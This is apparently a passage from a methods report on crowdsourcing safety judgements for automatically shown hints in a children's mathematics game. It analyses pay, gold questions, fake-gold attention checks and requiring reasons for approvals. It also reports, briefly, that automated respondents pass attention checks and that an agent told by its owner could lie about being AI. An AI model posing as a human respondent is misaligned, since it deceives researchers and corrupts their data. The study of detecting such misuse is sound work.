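Hartmann gave each person 48 of the 174 comments, about an hour's work, to limit fatigue. Every batch shared some comments, which makes it easier to compare people who otherwise judged different material. Someone with several accounts could exceed a limit on work per person, so enforcing one depends on the platform's identity checks.

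### Pay and the cost of discarded work

Prolific's *What is your pricing?* sets minimum pay of $8 an hour and recommends at least $12. Prolific adds a fee of 33.3% for universities and non-profits and 42.857% for companies. One judgement for every Riddle Books combination takes 450 hours, so a university would pay $4,800 at the minimum rate and $7,200 at the recommended one. A company would pay about $7,700 at the recommended rate.

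People often take longer than the requester expects, so Prolific calculates the hourly rate from the median time participants took. Xu and Malkin paid $1.25 for a survey they had designed to take five minutes, which is $15 an hour. The participants they did not suspect of using AI took a median of 372 seconds, so the actual rate was about $12 an hour.

Workers are entitled to fair pay whether or not it improves their work, but Prolific says that it does improve the data. Xu and Malkin offered the same pay on both platforms and got very different results. Hartmann's crowd workers averaged under 70% at £15 an hour, a very high rate for Prolific. Neither study varied the pay, so neither tests Prolific's claim, but good pay clearly doesn't guarantee good work.

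Requesters also pay for work they cannot use. Hartmann paid crowd workers $40.98 per 100 examples, but he discarded the work of 23 of the 41 self-declared experts after paying them all, which raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. The local students cost $68.75, and Hartmann concludes that they were cheaper per usable example.

That conclusion depends on how Hartmann selected people. He first removed those who did worse than chance on comments that required looking up the context, and then kept only the better half of the rest. The second step removes half of any group, however diligent. Of the 48 students and self-declared experts, 20 passed both steps, so only about eight can have failed the first. Even if all eight were crowd workers, removing just them would have raised the cost to only about $51. The selection also removed five of the seven students, but he did not adjust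 their cost. The same adjustment would raise it to about $241.

The crowd cost $59.82 per 100 correct answers, compared with $85.13 for the students. The crowd figure seems to leave out Prolific's fee, since £15 for 48 comments already comes to about $41 per 100 comments. Adding a third for the fee would bring the crowd to about $80, still slightly below the students. But nobody knows in advance which answers are correct, and every 100 correct answers from the crowd came with 46 wrong ones, compared with 24 from the students. For screening, where a wrong "yes" can hurt somebody, the students might be worth the extra money.

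Some of the errors came from the instructions, which treated words such as "everyone" inconsistently. Hartmann noticed this from the workers' comments. A requester who throws out low scorers without reading their comments could miss a fault in the task.

### Disturbing material

Screening exposes workers to actions that might do harm. A false hint in a mathematics game won't upset an adult, but it may upset workers to see violent images, abusive chatbot messages, or an ad that reminds them of a bereavement.

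Telling people what they will see before they accept the job adds almost nothing to its cost. Hartmann read all the comments beforehand, found that the only risk was controversial political opinions, and warned the crowd workers in the study description. Nobody can read all of 54,000 combinations, but a requester can read a sample and describe the worst of it.

Workers also need to be able to stop. Hartmann let them withdraw, but workers who leave can lose pay. Prolific does not charge the requester for people who return a study unfinished, so someone who stops halfway because of a distressing picture presumably earns nothing for the first half. Short batches reduce the loss, but more time goes to instructions. Prolific also lets requesters put screening questions first and pay a small amount to people they screen out, which could be used to pay those who read the warning and decline.

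Hiding each item until the worker chooses to see it, as Rastogi and colleagues did with their images, adds a little time. At two seconds per item, 54,000 items would take 30 extra hours, which would cost a university paying the recommended rate $480.

Warnings can also change the results, because the people who leave may be those most likely to object, such as parents who have lost a baby. The remaining workers would then permit more actions than the full group would have. Requesters should still give the warning, but they should count how many people decline and, for contested material, ask those affected more gently.

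### Workers who let a language model answer

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model when asked to summarise scientific abstracts. A few weeks later, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, gave a similar task to 168 workers on Prolific, without mentioning language models. Using a classifier trained on summaries written by people before such models were common and on summaries from GPT-4 and ChatGPT, they estimated that about a third of the workers' summaries were model-written. As a check, they compared the classifier's results with data it had not used, on who had copied text during the task. It flagged 55% of the summaries by people who had copied something and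 9% of the others.

They then split 720 workers into nine groups to test ways to reduce language-model use. Some workers read a direct request not to use language models, and others read only a request to summarise "in your own words". Some saw the abstract as an image, and others could not copy and paste. The table gives the classifier's estimate of language-model use in each group.

| | No obstacle | Abstract as image | Copy and paste disabled |
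|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

With about 80 people per group, small differences between groups mean little. Across all groups, the direct request and both obstacles reduced use significantly, but the indirect request did not. The most effective combinations nearly halved use.

Asking workers not to use a model seems to make them less willing to admit using one. With no obstacle in place, the direct request cut admitted use from 15.8% to 3.0%, but the classifier's estimate of use fell only from 27.6% to 24.0%. Of 31 workers who had left strong evidence of use, such as fragments of the ChatGPT page in their text, 11 admitted it.

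The countermeasures have other drawbacks. Blocking copy and paste removes one of the best signs that someone used a model. In the 2025 journal version, Veselovsky and Ribeiro also report that summaries kept 5.8% fewer of the important keywords when workers had read the direct request. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying on Mechanical Turk, 29.4% of the responses were useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. In addition, 13.7% of responses had no keystroke data, probably because those participants had tampered with the survey's code.

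More recent estimates of chatbot use on Prolific are lower. *A Penny for Your Prompts* reports 8%, and *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports about 9% of 928 participants in mid-2025, despite measures to deter it. A long summary is more tempting to outsource than a short survey answer, so the lower figures don't mean that workers have become more honest.

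Workers have even less reason to use a chatbot for a plain screening task, since clicking "yes" is quicker than describing a pupil's diagram to one. The risk is greater when they have to write a reason or a rule. Of the participants Xu and Malkin suspected of using a language model, only 67.4% correctly answered a multiple-choice comprehension question that current models answer easily, compared with 90.9% of the other participants. Xu and Malkin think the suspected participants may have used a model for the written answers and clicked through the rest. A screening worker who did the same could give a sensible reason for a careless "yes". But 41 of the 46 suspected participants came from Mechanical Turk and nearly everyone else came from Prolific, so the gap may only reflect the difference between the platforms. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research*, by contrast, participants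 who outsourced their answers did better than the rest.

Ordinary attention checks don't stop a capable model. According to *Who Answered This Survey?*, an automated respondent built by Westwood passed 99.8% of them. Gordon told Retraction Watch that the chatbots his team tested beat human respondents on nearly all measures of quality. These results show that AI agents can take surveys undetected, but not how many do. Xu and Malkin tested agents based on Claude, Gemini and Perplexity and found that they often identified themselves as AI and refused surveys meant for people. It is therefore worth asking respondents whether they are AI, although this will not catch an agent whose owner has told it to lie.

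Speed is also a poor guide to whether someone used a language model. In Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, 63.6% of the 44 researchers who had noticed language-model use named unusually fast work as a sign. But in Xu and Malkin's study, the people suspected of using a model took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes against six, though the difference was not statistically significant.

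Even good detectors flag some honest people. Prolific reports that its check for AI-written answers wrongly flags 0.6% of honest participants. If 8% of workers cheat and the check catches all of them, about 6% of the workers it flags are honest, but that share rises to 37% if only 1% cheat. Requesters can avoid punishing honest workers by discarding suspicious answers but still paying for them, as Xu and Malkin did.

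### When several workers ask the same model

Requesters often ask several people about the same pair because different workers are unlikely to make the same mistake. If three workers each have an independent 20% chance of permitting a harmful action, a majority will permit it 10.4% of the time, and all three will permit it 0.8% of the time. If all three copy their answers from one model that has the same 20% chance of permitting the action, both figures rise to 20%. The requester then pays three people for one opinion and may mistake their perfect agreement for a sign of quality.

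In a majority vote among three workers, two who copy the same model's answer are enough to decide the result. If 8% of workers copy that model, about 2% of panels will have at least two copiers. That share rises to 22% if 30% of workers copy, and to 93% if 84% do, the rate Xu and Malkin suspected on Mechanical Turk. Having workers copy from different models reduces the problem only partly, because the models learn from similar data and tend to make similar mistakes.

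Software that detects machine-written text is useless for yes-or-no answers, which have no style to analyse. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that needs neither text nor known answers. The requester has a language model answer the questions, then groups the questions by the model's answers. Within each group, a worker gains a point whenever her answer matches another worker's answer to the same question, and loses a point whenever it matches that worker's answer to a different question in the group. Her score is the average of these points.

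Suppose the model said "yes" to a group of hints, half of which are harmless. Two careful workers who are each right 90% of the time will agree on the same hint in 82% of cases. Their answers to two different hints will match in 50% of cases, so each scores the difference, 0.32. A worker who copies the model says "yes" to every hint in the group, while a careful worker says "yes" to half of them. Their answers therefore match 50% of the time whether the hints are the same or different, and the copier scores zero. Someone who clicks at random also scores zero. The method therefore rewards workers for information that the requester couldn't have got from the model.

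This depends on having enough honest workers to compare with. In the same example, if 84% of the other workers copy the model, a careful worker's expected score falls to about 0.05, which is hard to tell from zero. Careful workers also score zero on questions where the model is always right, because they have nothing to add, but copying does no harm on those questions.

Zhang and colleagues tested their assumptions on two sets of subjective labels and five kinds of language model. If the requester and the cheating workers used the same model, people's labels had more in common with each other than the models' labels did, after controlling for the model's answers. The method identified cheats in mixed crowds more reliably than the alternatives did, but the cheats were simulated.

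It can fail against people who cheat more cleverly. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a worker who thinks about each question but answers "yes" if either he or the model would. They regard this as impractical and closer to malice than laziness. But a worker who wants to be agreeable might do it without ill intent, and his answers would then include the model's wrong permissions as well as his own.

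## Filtering workers with test questions and tutorials

A requester can test any worker, human or program, by mixing in *gold questions*, to which the requester already knows the answers. In the Riddle Books task, workers saw a pupil's diagram and a hint, and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the hint applied. Mandel and colleagues put a gold question in every HIT and discarded the work of anyone who got one wrong.

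### Cheap and expensive gold

Test questions whose correct answer is "yes" need no extra work here, because each hint came with the diagram an expert wrote it for. Questions whose correct answer is "no" take expert time, because someone who knows the game has to find a diagram where the hint is wrong. Pairing hints and diagrams at random doesn't reliably produce these questions, since a hint often fits more than one diagram.

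A worker who approves everything will pass every gold question whose correct answer is "yes", while a careful worker may be removed for mistakenly rejecting a harmless pair. Someone who wrongly rejects one harmless pair in ten has a 90% chance of passing one such question, but only a 59% chance of passing five.

Workers who approve everything can lower precision a lot because they supply so many of the permissions. Suppose ten workers each judge 20 pairs, of which five are harmless. Eight of them each permit three harmless pairs and one harmful pair, and the other two approve everything. Those two produce 40 of the 72 permissions, and precision is 47%, compared with 75% without them. A test question whose correct answer is "no" could therefore raise precision a great deal if it catches such workers.

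Making "no" gold can take less work if errors are introduced into items known to be right, a method David Oleson and colleagues studied in *Programmatic Gold* (2011). An expert identifies workers' common mistakes and writes rules that build them into test questions, with a description of each error. A program can then apply the rules to many items. In Riddle Books, for example, if a hint tells the pupil to add a block to a diagram, a rule could draw that block in, which makes the hint wrong. Mandel and colleagues object that experts still have to spend significant time finding the mistakes and writing the rules.

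Workers may also memorise gold questions that they see repeatedly. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016), a study of whether workers' quality changes over time, avoided this by creating 11,290 different checks. Workers had to say whether a description matched an image, and each task of 58 questions included three checks. In checks where the correct answer was "no", the description and image were completely mismatched, such as "A very tall sailboat" with a picture of a woman in a white dress. The Riddle Books equivalent would be a hint about flying cats paired with a story that has no cats. A worker could answer such a question without understanding the mathematics, so it would catch only those who don't read.

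The requester must also decide how many mistakes to allow. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) had people label posts about well-being, with three checks in every 30 posts, and discarded a person's labels only after two failures. An attentive worker who slips on 5% of checks would fail that test 0.7% of the time. With five checks and no mistakes allowed, the same worker would fail 23% of the time. But the stricter rule is much better at catching careless workers. Someone who answers yes-or-no checks at random has a 3% chance of passing it, compared with a 50% chance of getting at least two out of three right.

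### Experiment 1

In the first of their four Riddle Books experiments, Mandel and colleagues compared more training with more testing. Every worker began with a three-question tutorial that explained why each answer was right or wrong, followed by six questions. The researchers randomly assigned workers to one of four versions:

- Baseline: the short tutorial and one "yes" gold question per HIT.
- Extra tutorials: in the first HIT, five of the six questions after the tutorial also came with explanations.
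- Extra gold: in the first HIT, five of the six questions were gold, including some with the answer "no".
- Fake gold: some questions showed an invented hint that was wrong for every diagram.

They invented fake gold to provide "no" questions without expert work. For a task on Mechanical Turk, they suggest a hint such as "Keep up the good work! You only have [n] questions left", with n counting down to the end of the HIT. This message addresses the worker and makes no sense as advice to a child about a diagram. For an advertising system, they suggest an image that praises the worker in the same way.

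They expected all three alternatives to improve precision. They also expected fake gold to produce more useful work than the extra tutorials or extra gold, which leave only one question with an unknown answer in the first HIT.

In the experiment, 68 participants completed 111 HITs. Travis Mandel, the first author, judged whether each permission was correct without seeing which version it came from. The table covers only workers who passed the gold questions. The last column is calculated from the reported precision.

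| | Permissions | Workers who gave them | Precision | Correct permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 37 | 5 | 27% | 10 |
| Extra tutorials | 28 | 6 | 25% | 7 |
| Extra gold | 6 | 3 | about 50% | 3 |
| Fake gold | 9 | 6 | 61% | 5 or 6 |

The text of the papers doesn't give a precision for extra gold. The 50% is inferred from the reported p-value for the comparison with fake gold, which three correct out of six reproduces.

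These permissions all came from 20 of the 68 participants. The other 48 must have failed a gold question or approved nothing, but the papers do not report how many did each.

Fake gold produced fewer correct permissions than the baseline or the extra tutorials, but only three or four wrong ones, compared with 27 in the baseline and 21 with extra tutorials. This is what one would expect if the invented hint removed a few workers who approved nearly everything.

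### Why more training did not help

Workers with extra tutorials saw eight explained questions instead of three, but their precision was no higher. Mandel and colleagues (2019) suggested that workers who see many questions with the answers supplied may conclude that the task is mostly training and put in little effort. Alternatively, some workers may be impossible to train for such a complex task because they lack the time or motivation, or are distracted.

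In the 2020 version, Mandel and colleagues instead suggest that the simple yes-or-no format led workers to underestimate how much thought the task needed. This could explain the poor baseline results, but it is less convincing for the extra tutorials, since five more explanations of why an answer was wrong should have shown workers that the task was hard.

They tested none of these explanations, and the result is uncertain. With seven correct permissions out of 28, the 95% confidence interval for precision runs from about 11% to 45%, even assuming the answers are independent. Extra tutorials could have raised precision by ten points or more without the experiment detecting it.

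Workers could also click through the tutorial explanations without reading them and still go on to the paid questions. Other projects require workers to pass a test first. In *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026), workers had to pass a quiz on the definitions before rating dialogues. The study then gave them hidden test questions with expert-checked answers and excluded anyone who agreed with the experts less than 30% of the time.

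*RiskCueBench* (2026), which needed labels for videos of dangerous situations, set a much higher standard. Mechanical Turk workers first labelled 50 videos that experts had already labelled, and had to agree with the experts on more than 98% of the categories. If each video has one category, workers had to get all 50 right. A worker with 95% accuracy would have an 8% chance of passing, and one with 99% accuracy would have a 61% chance. The final group had seven workers.

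A test this strict would suit Riddle Books, where precision matters more than speed, if enough workers could pass it. But for seven people to cover all 54,000 pairs once, each would have to judge more than 7,700, which would take about 64 hours at half a minute a pair. Neither study compared its workers with an untested group, so we don't know how much the tests improved the results.

### One answer decides the significance of the fake-gold result

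Mandel and colleagues report that fake gold had significantly higher precision than both the baseline (p = .047) and extra tutorials (p = .042). They used Fisher's exact test, which is suitable for small samples. It gives the probability that a difference at least as unlikely as the observed one would arise by chance if both groups really had the same precision.

The reported precision of 61% does not match a whole number of correct answers out of nine, since five would give 56% and six would give 67%. It does match 5.5, so perhaps Mandel gave half a mark for a borderline hint. A precision of 45% for 37 permissions in a later experiment also fits a half mark, at 16.5 correct. The 61% could also be a misprint for 67%.

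The claim that fake gold beats the baseline depends on how one person judged one answer. Recalculating the test with six correct out of nine, compared with ten out of 37 in the baseline, reproduces the published p = .047. If that answer is counted as wrong, leaving five out of nine, p rises to .13, which is not significant at the usual .05 level.

Fisher's test also treats every answer as independent, but a worker who misunderstands the task will make the same mistake repeatedly. Workers could complete up to five HITs, which together contained 29 questions in the baseline, not counting the gold questions. One careless worker could therefore have supplied 29 of the 37 baseline permissions, and that person's answers could largely explain the low precision. A fairer test would compare workers instead of answers, but with six workers in one group and five in the other, only a very large difference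 would be significant.

### The advantage disappeared in later experiments

Mandel and colleagues used fake gold again in two later experiments, as the standard against which they measured other designs:

| | Permissions | Workers | Permissions checked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 9 | 6 | 9 | 61% |
| Experiment 2 | 23 | 14 | 23 | 30% |
| Experiment 4 | 269 | 26 | 98 | 24% |

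If the first result is counted as six out of nine, about 37 of the 130 permissions they checked were correct. That is 28%, almost the same as the baseline's 27% in Experiment 1.

In the 2019 version, Mandel and colleagues suspect that an influx of bots caused the low figure in Experiment 4. The 2020 version reports the figure without discussing the fall. Bots may have contributed, but the biggest drop came earlier, between Experiments 1 and 2. The further fall from 30% to 24% is small enough to be due to chance.

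A simpler explanation is that the first result was lucky. Mandel and colleagues chose fake gold for further work because it had done best among four versions, each tested with only a handful of workers. The best result from several small groups tends to have benefited from chance, so the same version usually does worse when tested again.

Experiment 4 did not include a new baseline run, so workers in general may have got worse while fake gold still helped. In that case, a new baseline run would have had a precision below 24%. The published data neither support this explanation nor rule it out.

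Experiment 4 shows that people who approve many hints can pass the fake-gold check. The 117 HITs contained at most seven questions each, including at least one gold question, which leaves no more than 702 real questions. The workers who passed gave 269 permissions, so they approved at least 38% of the pairs they judged, and about three-quarters of those approvals were wrong. By contrast, in the Experiment 3 group that had to explain each "yes", only 10.3% of answers were "yes".

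### What a precision of 27% means

Neither version of the study reports the share of pairs that are harmless, which is the precision that random approval would achieve. Without that base rate, readers can't tell whether a precision of 27% is evidence of skill. It would be better than random if 15% of pairs were harmless, but worse than random if 40% were.

Precision and the base rate determine how many times more likely a worker is to permit a harmless pair than a harmful one. A base rate of 15% means 15 harmless pairs for every 85 harmful ones, and a precision of 27% means 27 correct permissions for every 73 wrong ones. Dividing 27/73 by 15/85 gives 2.1, so workers would be about twice as likely to permit a harmless pair as a harmful one. A ratio of 1 would mean that their answers carry no information.

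| Base rate | Baseline (27%) | Fake gold, Experiment 1 (61%) | Fake gold, Experiment 4 (24%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2.1 | 8.9 | 1.8 |
| 27% | 1.0 | 4.2 | 0.9 |
| 40% | 0.6 | 2.3 | 0.5 |

The missing base rate doesn't affect comparisons within an experiment. All versions of the task drew hints and diagrams at random, so the share of harmless pairs should have been about the same in each.

In one group in Experiment 3, workers approved 32.5% of pairs, and 45% of those approvals were correct. Roughly 15% of the group's pairs were therefore both harmless and approved, so the base rate of harmless pairs is probably at least that high. This estimate is rough because the group gave only 37 approvals.

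The other clue to the base rate is in the extra tutorials. The researchers went through randomly selected pairs and wrote explanations, and three of the five questions they used had the answer "yes". This would suggest a high base rate if they took the first five pairs they came across, but they may have chosen a mixture on purpose. Even a random sample of five would be compatible with a base rate anywhere between 15% and 95%.

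An expert could have measured the base rate to within about seven percentage points in 100 minutes, by judging 200 random pairs at half a minute each. Mandel judged 200 permissions for Experiment 4 alone.

### Fake gold as an attention check

Mandel and colleagues describe fake gold as a basic attention check that could be useful in crowdsourcing generally. They argue that it tests whether workers consider both the diagram and the hint, because the diagram changes each time. But the correct answer is "no" whatever the diagram shows, so a worker who reads only the hint will always get it right:

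| Worker | "Yes" gold | "No" gold with a real hint | Fake gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | Passes | Fails | Passes only by misclicking |
| Refuses everything | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Clicks at random | Passes half the time | Passes half the time | Passes half the time |
| Reads the hint but ignores the diagram | Depends on luck | Depends on luck | Passes |
| Reads both but misunderstands the mathematics | Often fails | Often fails | Passes |

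The last two rows may explain the low precision in the later experiments. Judging a hint requires comparing it with the diagram, and fake gold does not test that skill.

The changing diagram also does little to prevent memorisation, because a worker who has seen one message about the number of questions left will recognise the next. An attentive worker might also mistake the message for a real note from the website, or decide that a little encouragement won't harm a child. Requesters can reduce these problems by inventing several hints, such as instructions for a different game, and trying them on a few people known to be careful.

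Even so, fake gold is useful because it takes a few minutes to write, requires no expert and catches workers who approve everything. It is particularly helpful when an action is harmless almost everywhere. Mandel and colleagues give the example of braking a car, where experts might have to search for a long time to find an unsafe situation. But approving everything already gives high precision for such actions, so the workers whom fake gold removes do less harm.

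No later study seems to have reused fake gold in this form, but survey companies use a similar idea. CloudResearch's *The Acquiescence Trap* describes using questions about places and products that do not exist to catch people who say "yes" to everything, hoping to qualify for more surveys. The company sells this check, so its claim that the questions are much harder to game needs independent confirmation.

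Passing an attention check is weak evidence of careful work. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (2026) analyses a survey in which Berinsky and colleagues gave each respondent four checks in random order. The questions appeared to ask about topics such as favourite colour, but the instructions told people to select particular answers. Results on the four checks correlated only modestly. If all four measured the same stable quality, people who passed one should usually have passed the others. The paper concludes that those who pass need not be representative of truly attentive respondents.

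Failing a check can also have several causes. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of crowd workers passed a check designed to be simple and visible, even though they were offered a bonus for passing. Most of the workers may have been careless, or the check may have been harder to notice than the researchers thought, although two language models, Gemma3 and o3-mini, passed it. The researchers spent almost £800 on human ratings and concluded that crowd workers are unsuitable for tasks with long texts and potentially subjective judgements.

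Projects can use test results to guide workers as well as to remove them. For a dataset of people's preferences between AI answers, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) made 9.4% of the training tasks attention tests. The project removed more than 350 people who failed several quality checks, but it mainly responded to poor work by giving more guidance. Guidance helps workers who misunderstand the task but wastes time on those who aren't trying. Failing a fake-gold test suggests that a worker wasn't paying attention, while a worker who answers wrongly about a real hint may need an explanation.

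Most researchers do less checking than any of these projects. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) reviewed papers that use people to evaluate long texts written by language models. It found that only 6% reported filtering their data, for instance with attention checks, and 22% reported some procedure to ensure quality.

The workers' own mistakes may be the best source of "no" gold for Riddle Books. By the end of Experiment 1, Mandel had judged 80 permissions and found more than 50 of them wrong. Each wrong permission involves a real hint paired with a real diagram, and came from a worker who had passed the other checks. A second expert should confirm the answers before they are used, because a borderline case would penalise good workers. Checking 50 of them at half a minute each would take 25 minutes. The mistakes would also show which misunderstandings are common, which an expert needs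 to know to write rules for programmatic gold.

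## Asking workers to judge one case at a time

Filtering workers still left many wrong permissions, so Mandel and colleagues changed the task to make workers think harder before answering "yes".

### What the worker sees

In the case-by-case screen, workers see one hint and one diagram, taken from those of thousands of real pupils, and judge whether the hint applies. In the flying-cats example that Mandel and colleagues use, the right answer is "no", because the pupil has already drawn a block of 6 for the cats. To see this, a worker has to understand what step the hint suggests, check whether the pupil has already done it, and recognise that the 6 stands for the cats. A worker who skips the last two steps clicks "yes", because the hint sounds sensible and fits a story about cats.

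This sort of mistake is likely because the format resembles much easier work. In *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*, Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016) found that workers needed an average of 4.25 seconds to decide whether a tweet was positive. In a pilot of the Riddle Books task, nine questions took about five and a half minutes, or 37 seconds each, although that version also included some written explanations. Workers who are used to labelling tweets may well approach the Riddle Books task the same way.

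The question is also ambiguous. The constraint is supposed to record whether a hint would do harm, but workers judge whether it "applies". A hint such as "read the story again" would harm nobody, yet one worker might say it applies to every diagram and another that it applies to none. The diagrams pose a smaller problem, because the game treats some slightly different ones, such as mirror images, as the same state. If a hint mentions the block on the left, a worker could correctly approve it for one version and the system could then show it with the other.

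### Trying the task on a few people first

A requester can find many such faults by giving the task to a handful of workers and asking what confused them. In *Prototype Tasks*, Gaikwad, Chhibber and colleagues tested this with seven experienced requesters, who each designed three tasks: sorting websites by their stance on legalising marijuana, copying the answer to a search query from a web page, and summarising a video. A few workers tried each task and commented on it, and the requesters revised their designs. New workers then did either the original or the revised version, and the requesters compared the results without knowing which was which. They preferred the revised version's results in 51 of 82 comparisons (62%).

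Workers were assigned to versions at random, so the difference is good evidence that unclear tasks cause some of the bad work that requesters blame on workers. It is weaker evidence that workers' comments help, because no requesters revised their tasks without comments, and a second look alone may have helped. The researchers also chose tasks that people easily misread, which makes the result less general but more relevant to Riddle Books. Of the comments, 49% were about the interface and accessibility. Others pointed out vague instructions, missing examples and bad grammar.

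Gaikwad and colleagues recommend three to seven workers for a pilot. If 30% of workers share a misunderstanding, a pilot with five people has an 83% chance of including at least one of them. If only 10% share it, the chance is 41%, so a small pilot mainly reveals common misunderstandings.

For screening, it makes sense to pilot the task on pairs whose answers an expert already knows, including several plausible but wrong hints, and to have workers explain every answer. If four out of five workers approve the flying-cats hint for the same reason, the instructions probably need another example. If their reasons are all different or empty, the task may be too hard or the pay too low. Mandel and colleagues used their pilot to set pay at $0.93 per HIT, or about $10 an hour. They also tried promising bonuses, which did not seem to work.

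### Four changes to the screen

Mandel and colleagues built four variants of the task on top of fake gold, their test with an invented hint that is always wrong.

*Continuity* keeps the same diagram for the whole HIT and changes only the hint, highlighting what has changed. The worker has to understand only one diagram, which should leave more attention for the hints. But a worker who misreads the diagram will judge every hint in the HIT based on that misreading.

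*Skip* adds a large button between "yes" and "no", with a note that there is no penalty for using it. The button is meant to make workers consider whether they are sure. Skipping brings up another question of the same kind, so workers can't use it to avoid the test questions or shorten the HIT. The requester could also use skips to choose which pairs to send to an expert, since a plain "no" may mean either doubt or a firm refusal.

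With *two-sided explanation*, workers must enter a reason in a text box after either answer before moving on. Text and arrows show them that they can still change their answer.

*One-sided explanation* asks workers for a reason only when they answer "yes". It was meant to make "no" the default, so that careless or tired workers would choose it and careful ones would think again before approving a hint.

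In both explanation designs, the reason had to be at least eight words long and at or above a fifth-grade reading level on the Flesch-Kincaid scale. This scale estimates the US school grade needed to read a text as 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59, so it doesn't measure meaning. "The diagram has no block for the flying cats" is a good reason to show a hint about adding one, but it would fail with a score of about 3.7. "This educational hint is definitely good for everybody" scores about 14 and would pass, even though it doesn't mention the diagram. A requester who wants specific reasons would do better to reject those that mention nothing in the diagram.

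### The earlier evidence on written reasons

The explanation designs build on *MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016), which asked Mechanical Turk workers whether a sentence showed that a person had lived in a certain place. The rules were easy to get wrong. For example, holding national office in a country counted as living there, but merely working there did not.

A control group of 51 workers only answered the questions and got 59% right. Another 116 workers answered each question, justified their answer, read an argument for the opposite answer, and then decided whether to switch. They got 66% right before reading the opposing arguments and 71% afterwards.

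Riddle Books has no opposing arguments, so the relevant gain is the first seven points (p = .022), but writing justifications may not have caused it. These workers could earn a bonus for each good argument, so they had another reason to try harder, and Drapeau and colleagues could not rule out that the extra work had driven away the weaker workers. The justification came after the answer, so it cannot have improved that answer. Workers may have been more careful because they expected to defend their choice, or they may have learned from justifying earlier ones.

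Applying the result to screening raises a more serious problem. Drapeau and colleagues chose sentences that were positive instances of "lived in", so the right answer seems always to have been "true". If so, a worker who clicked "true" every time would have scored 100%, and nobody could have wrongly answered "true", the equivalent of wrongly permitting an action. The reported 59% and 66% would then measure recall, which matters less for screening than precision.

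They also used the Flesch-Kincaid scale, but to select workers. Workers whose justifications were usually more complex than the median reached 78% accuracy after reading opposing arguments, compared with 71% for all workers. But only 63% of their first answers were right. Complex writing was associated with a better response to arguments but not with better initial judgement, so there is little reason to expect the reading-level rule in Riddle Books to identify good judges.

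The full MicroTalk method asks for justifications and shows opposing arguments only when they are needed. For the same money, it reached 84% accuracy with selected workers, compared with 58% for a simple majority vote. But workers took a median of 25 minutes to get through 20 sentences, compared with 15 minutes when they only gave answers. In *Cicero*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2019) had workers argue with each other in real time. They report a gain of 16.7 percentage points in individual accuracy on this kind of task, compared with 6.8 for earlier argument systems.

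### Experiments 2 and 3

Experiment 2 compared fake gold alone with three of the variants, using 263 HITs and 127 participants. Experiment 3 compared the two explanation designs, using 152 HITs and 92 participants. The table covers workers who passed the test questions, and the 95% intervals are calculated from the published counts.

| | Permissions | Workers who gave them | Precision | 95% interval |
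|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: fake gold alone | 23 | 14 | 30% | 16–51% |
| Experiment 2: continuity | 26 | 15 | 30–65% | |
| Experiment 2: skip | 33 | 13 | 30–65% | |
| Experiment 2: one-sided explanation | 15 | 9 | 87% | 62–96% |
| Experiment 3: one-sided explanation | 11 | 8 | 73% | 43–90% |
| Experiment 3: two-sided explanation | 37 | 17 | 45% | 30–60% |

Mandel and colleagues give no exact precision for continuity and skip. They say both appeared to do better than fake gold alone, and that no design without one-sided explanation exceeded 65% precision in any experiment. They report no significance test for either change, so it is unclear whether either helped.

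One-sided explanation clearly beat fake gold alone (p < .01). Unlike the first fake-gold result, this one does not depend on a single judgement. Thirteen of the 15 permissions were correct, and if Mandel, who marked them, had counted two of those 13 as wrong, p would still be about .02. The design also does not seem to have reduced the number of correct permissions, which was 13, compared with about seven for fake gold alone. The comparison is rough because the number of HITs in each group is not published.

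In Experiment 3, precision did not differ significantly between the two explanation designs (p = .12), even with the one-tailed test Mandel and colleagues used, which counts only a difference in the expected direction. The usual two-tailed test gives about .17. But workers said "yes" much more often with two-sided explanation (32.5% of usable answers) than with one-sided (10.3%), and this difference was significant (p < .001).

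Together, the two one-sided groups gave 21 correct permissions out of 26, or 81%, with an interval of 62% to 91%. These intervals also treat answers as independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. It still seems safe to say that one-sided explanation produces better permissions than the plain yes-or-no screen. But 26 answers are too few to tell whether the share of correct permissions is nearer to 65% or 90%, a difference that would matter a great deal to the children.

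These figures also cover only the workers who passed the filters. The percentages of "yes" answers imply about 107 usable answers in one group of Experiment 3 and 114 in the other. The 152 HITs contained nearly 1,000 questions, so even if half were test questions, the filters discarded more than half of the answers to the real ones.

### What the extra precision costs

Multiplying each group's share of "yes" answers by its precision shows what 100 usable answers produced in Experiment 3:

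| | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|
| Correct permissions | 7.5 | 14.6 |
| Wrong permissions | 2.8 | 17.9 |
| Pairs blocked | 89.7 | 67.5 |

Asking for a reason only after "yes" removed 84% of the wrong permissions that the two-sided design let through, but also about half of the correct ones. The two-sided design gave 22.2 more permissions, of which 7.1 were correct and 15.1 wrong. Choosing it means accepting about two more bad hints for each additional good one, which would be hard to defend when the hints go straight to children.

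Two-sided explanation is easier to defend if an expert checks every permission first. The expert would check 2.2 permissions for each correct one, compared with 1.4 for one-sided explanation, but would end up with twice as many correct hints from the same number of usable answers.

Mandel and colleagues also suggest two alternatives, which they did not test. If missing a harmless pair is worse than permitting a harmful one, the requester could ask for reasons only after "no". For tasks in between, the requester could ask for reasons at random, with separate, adjustable probabilities for "yes" and "no".

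### Better thinking or an easier "no"

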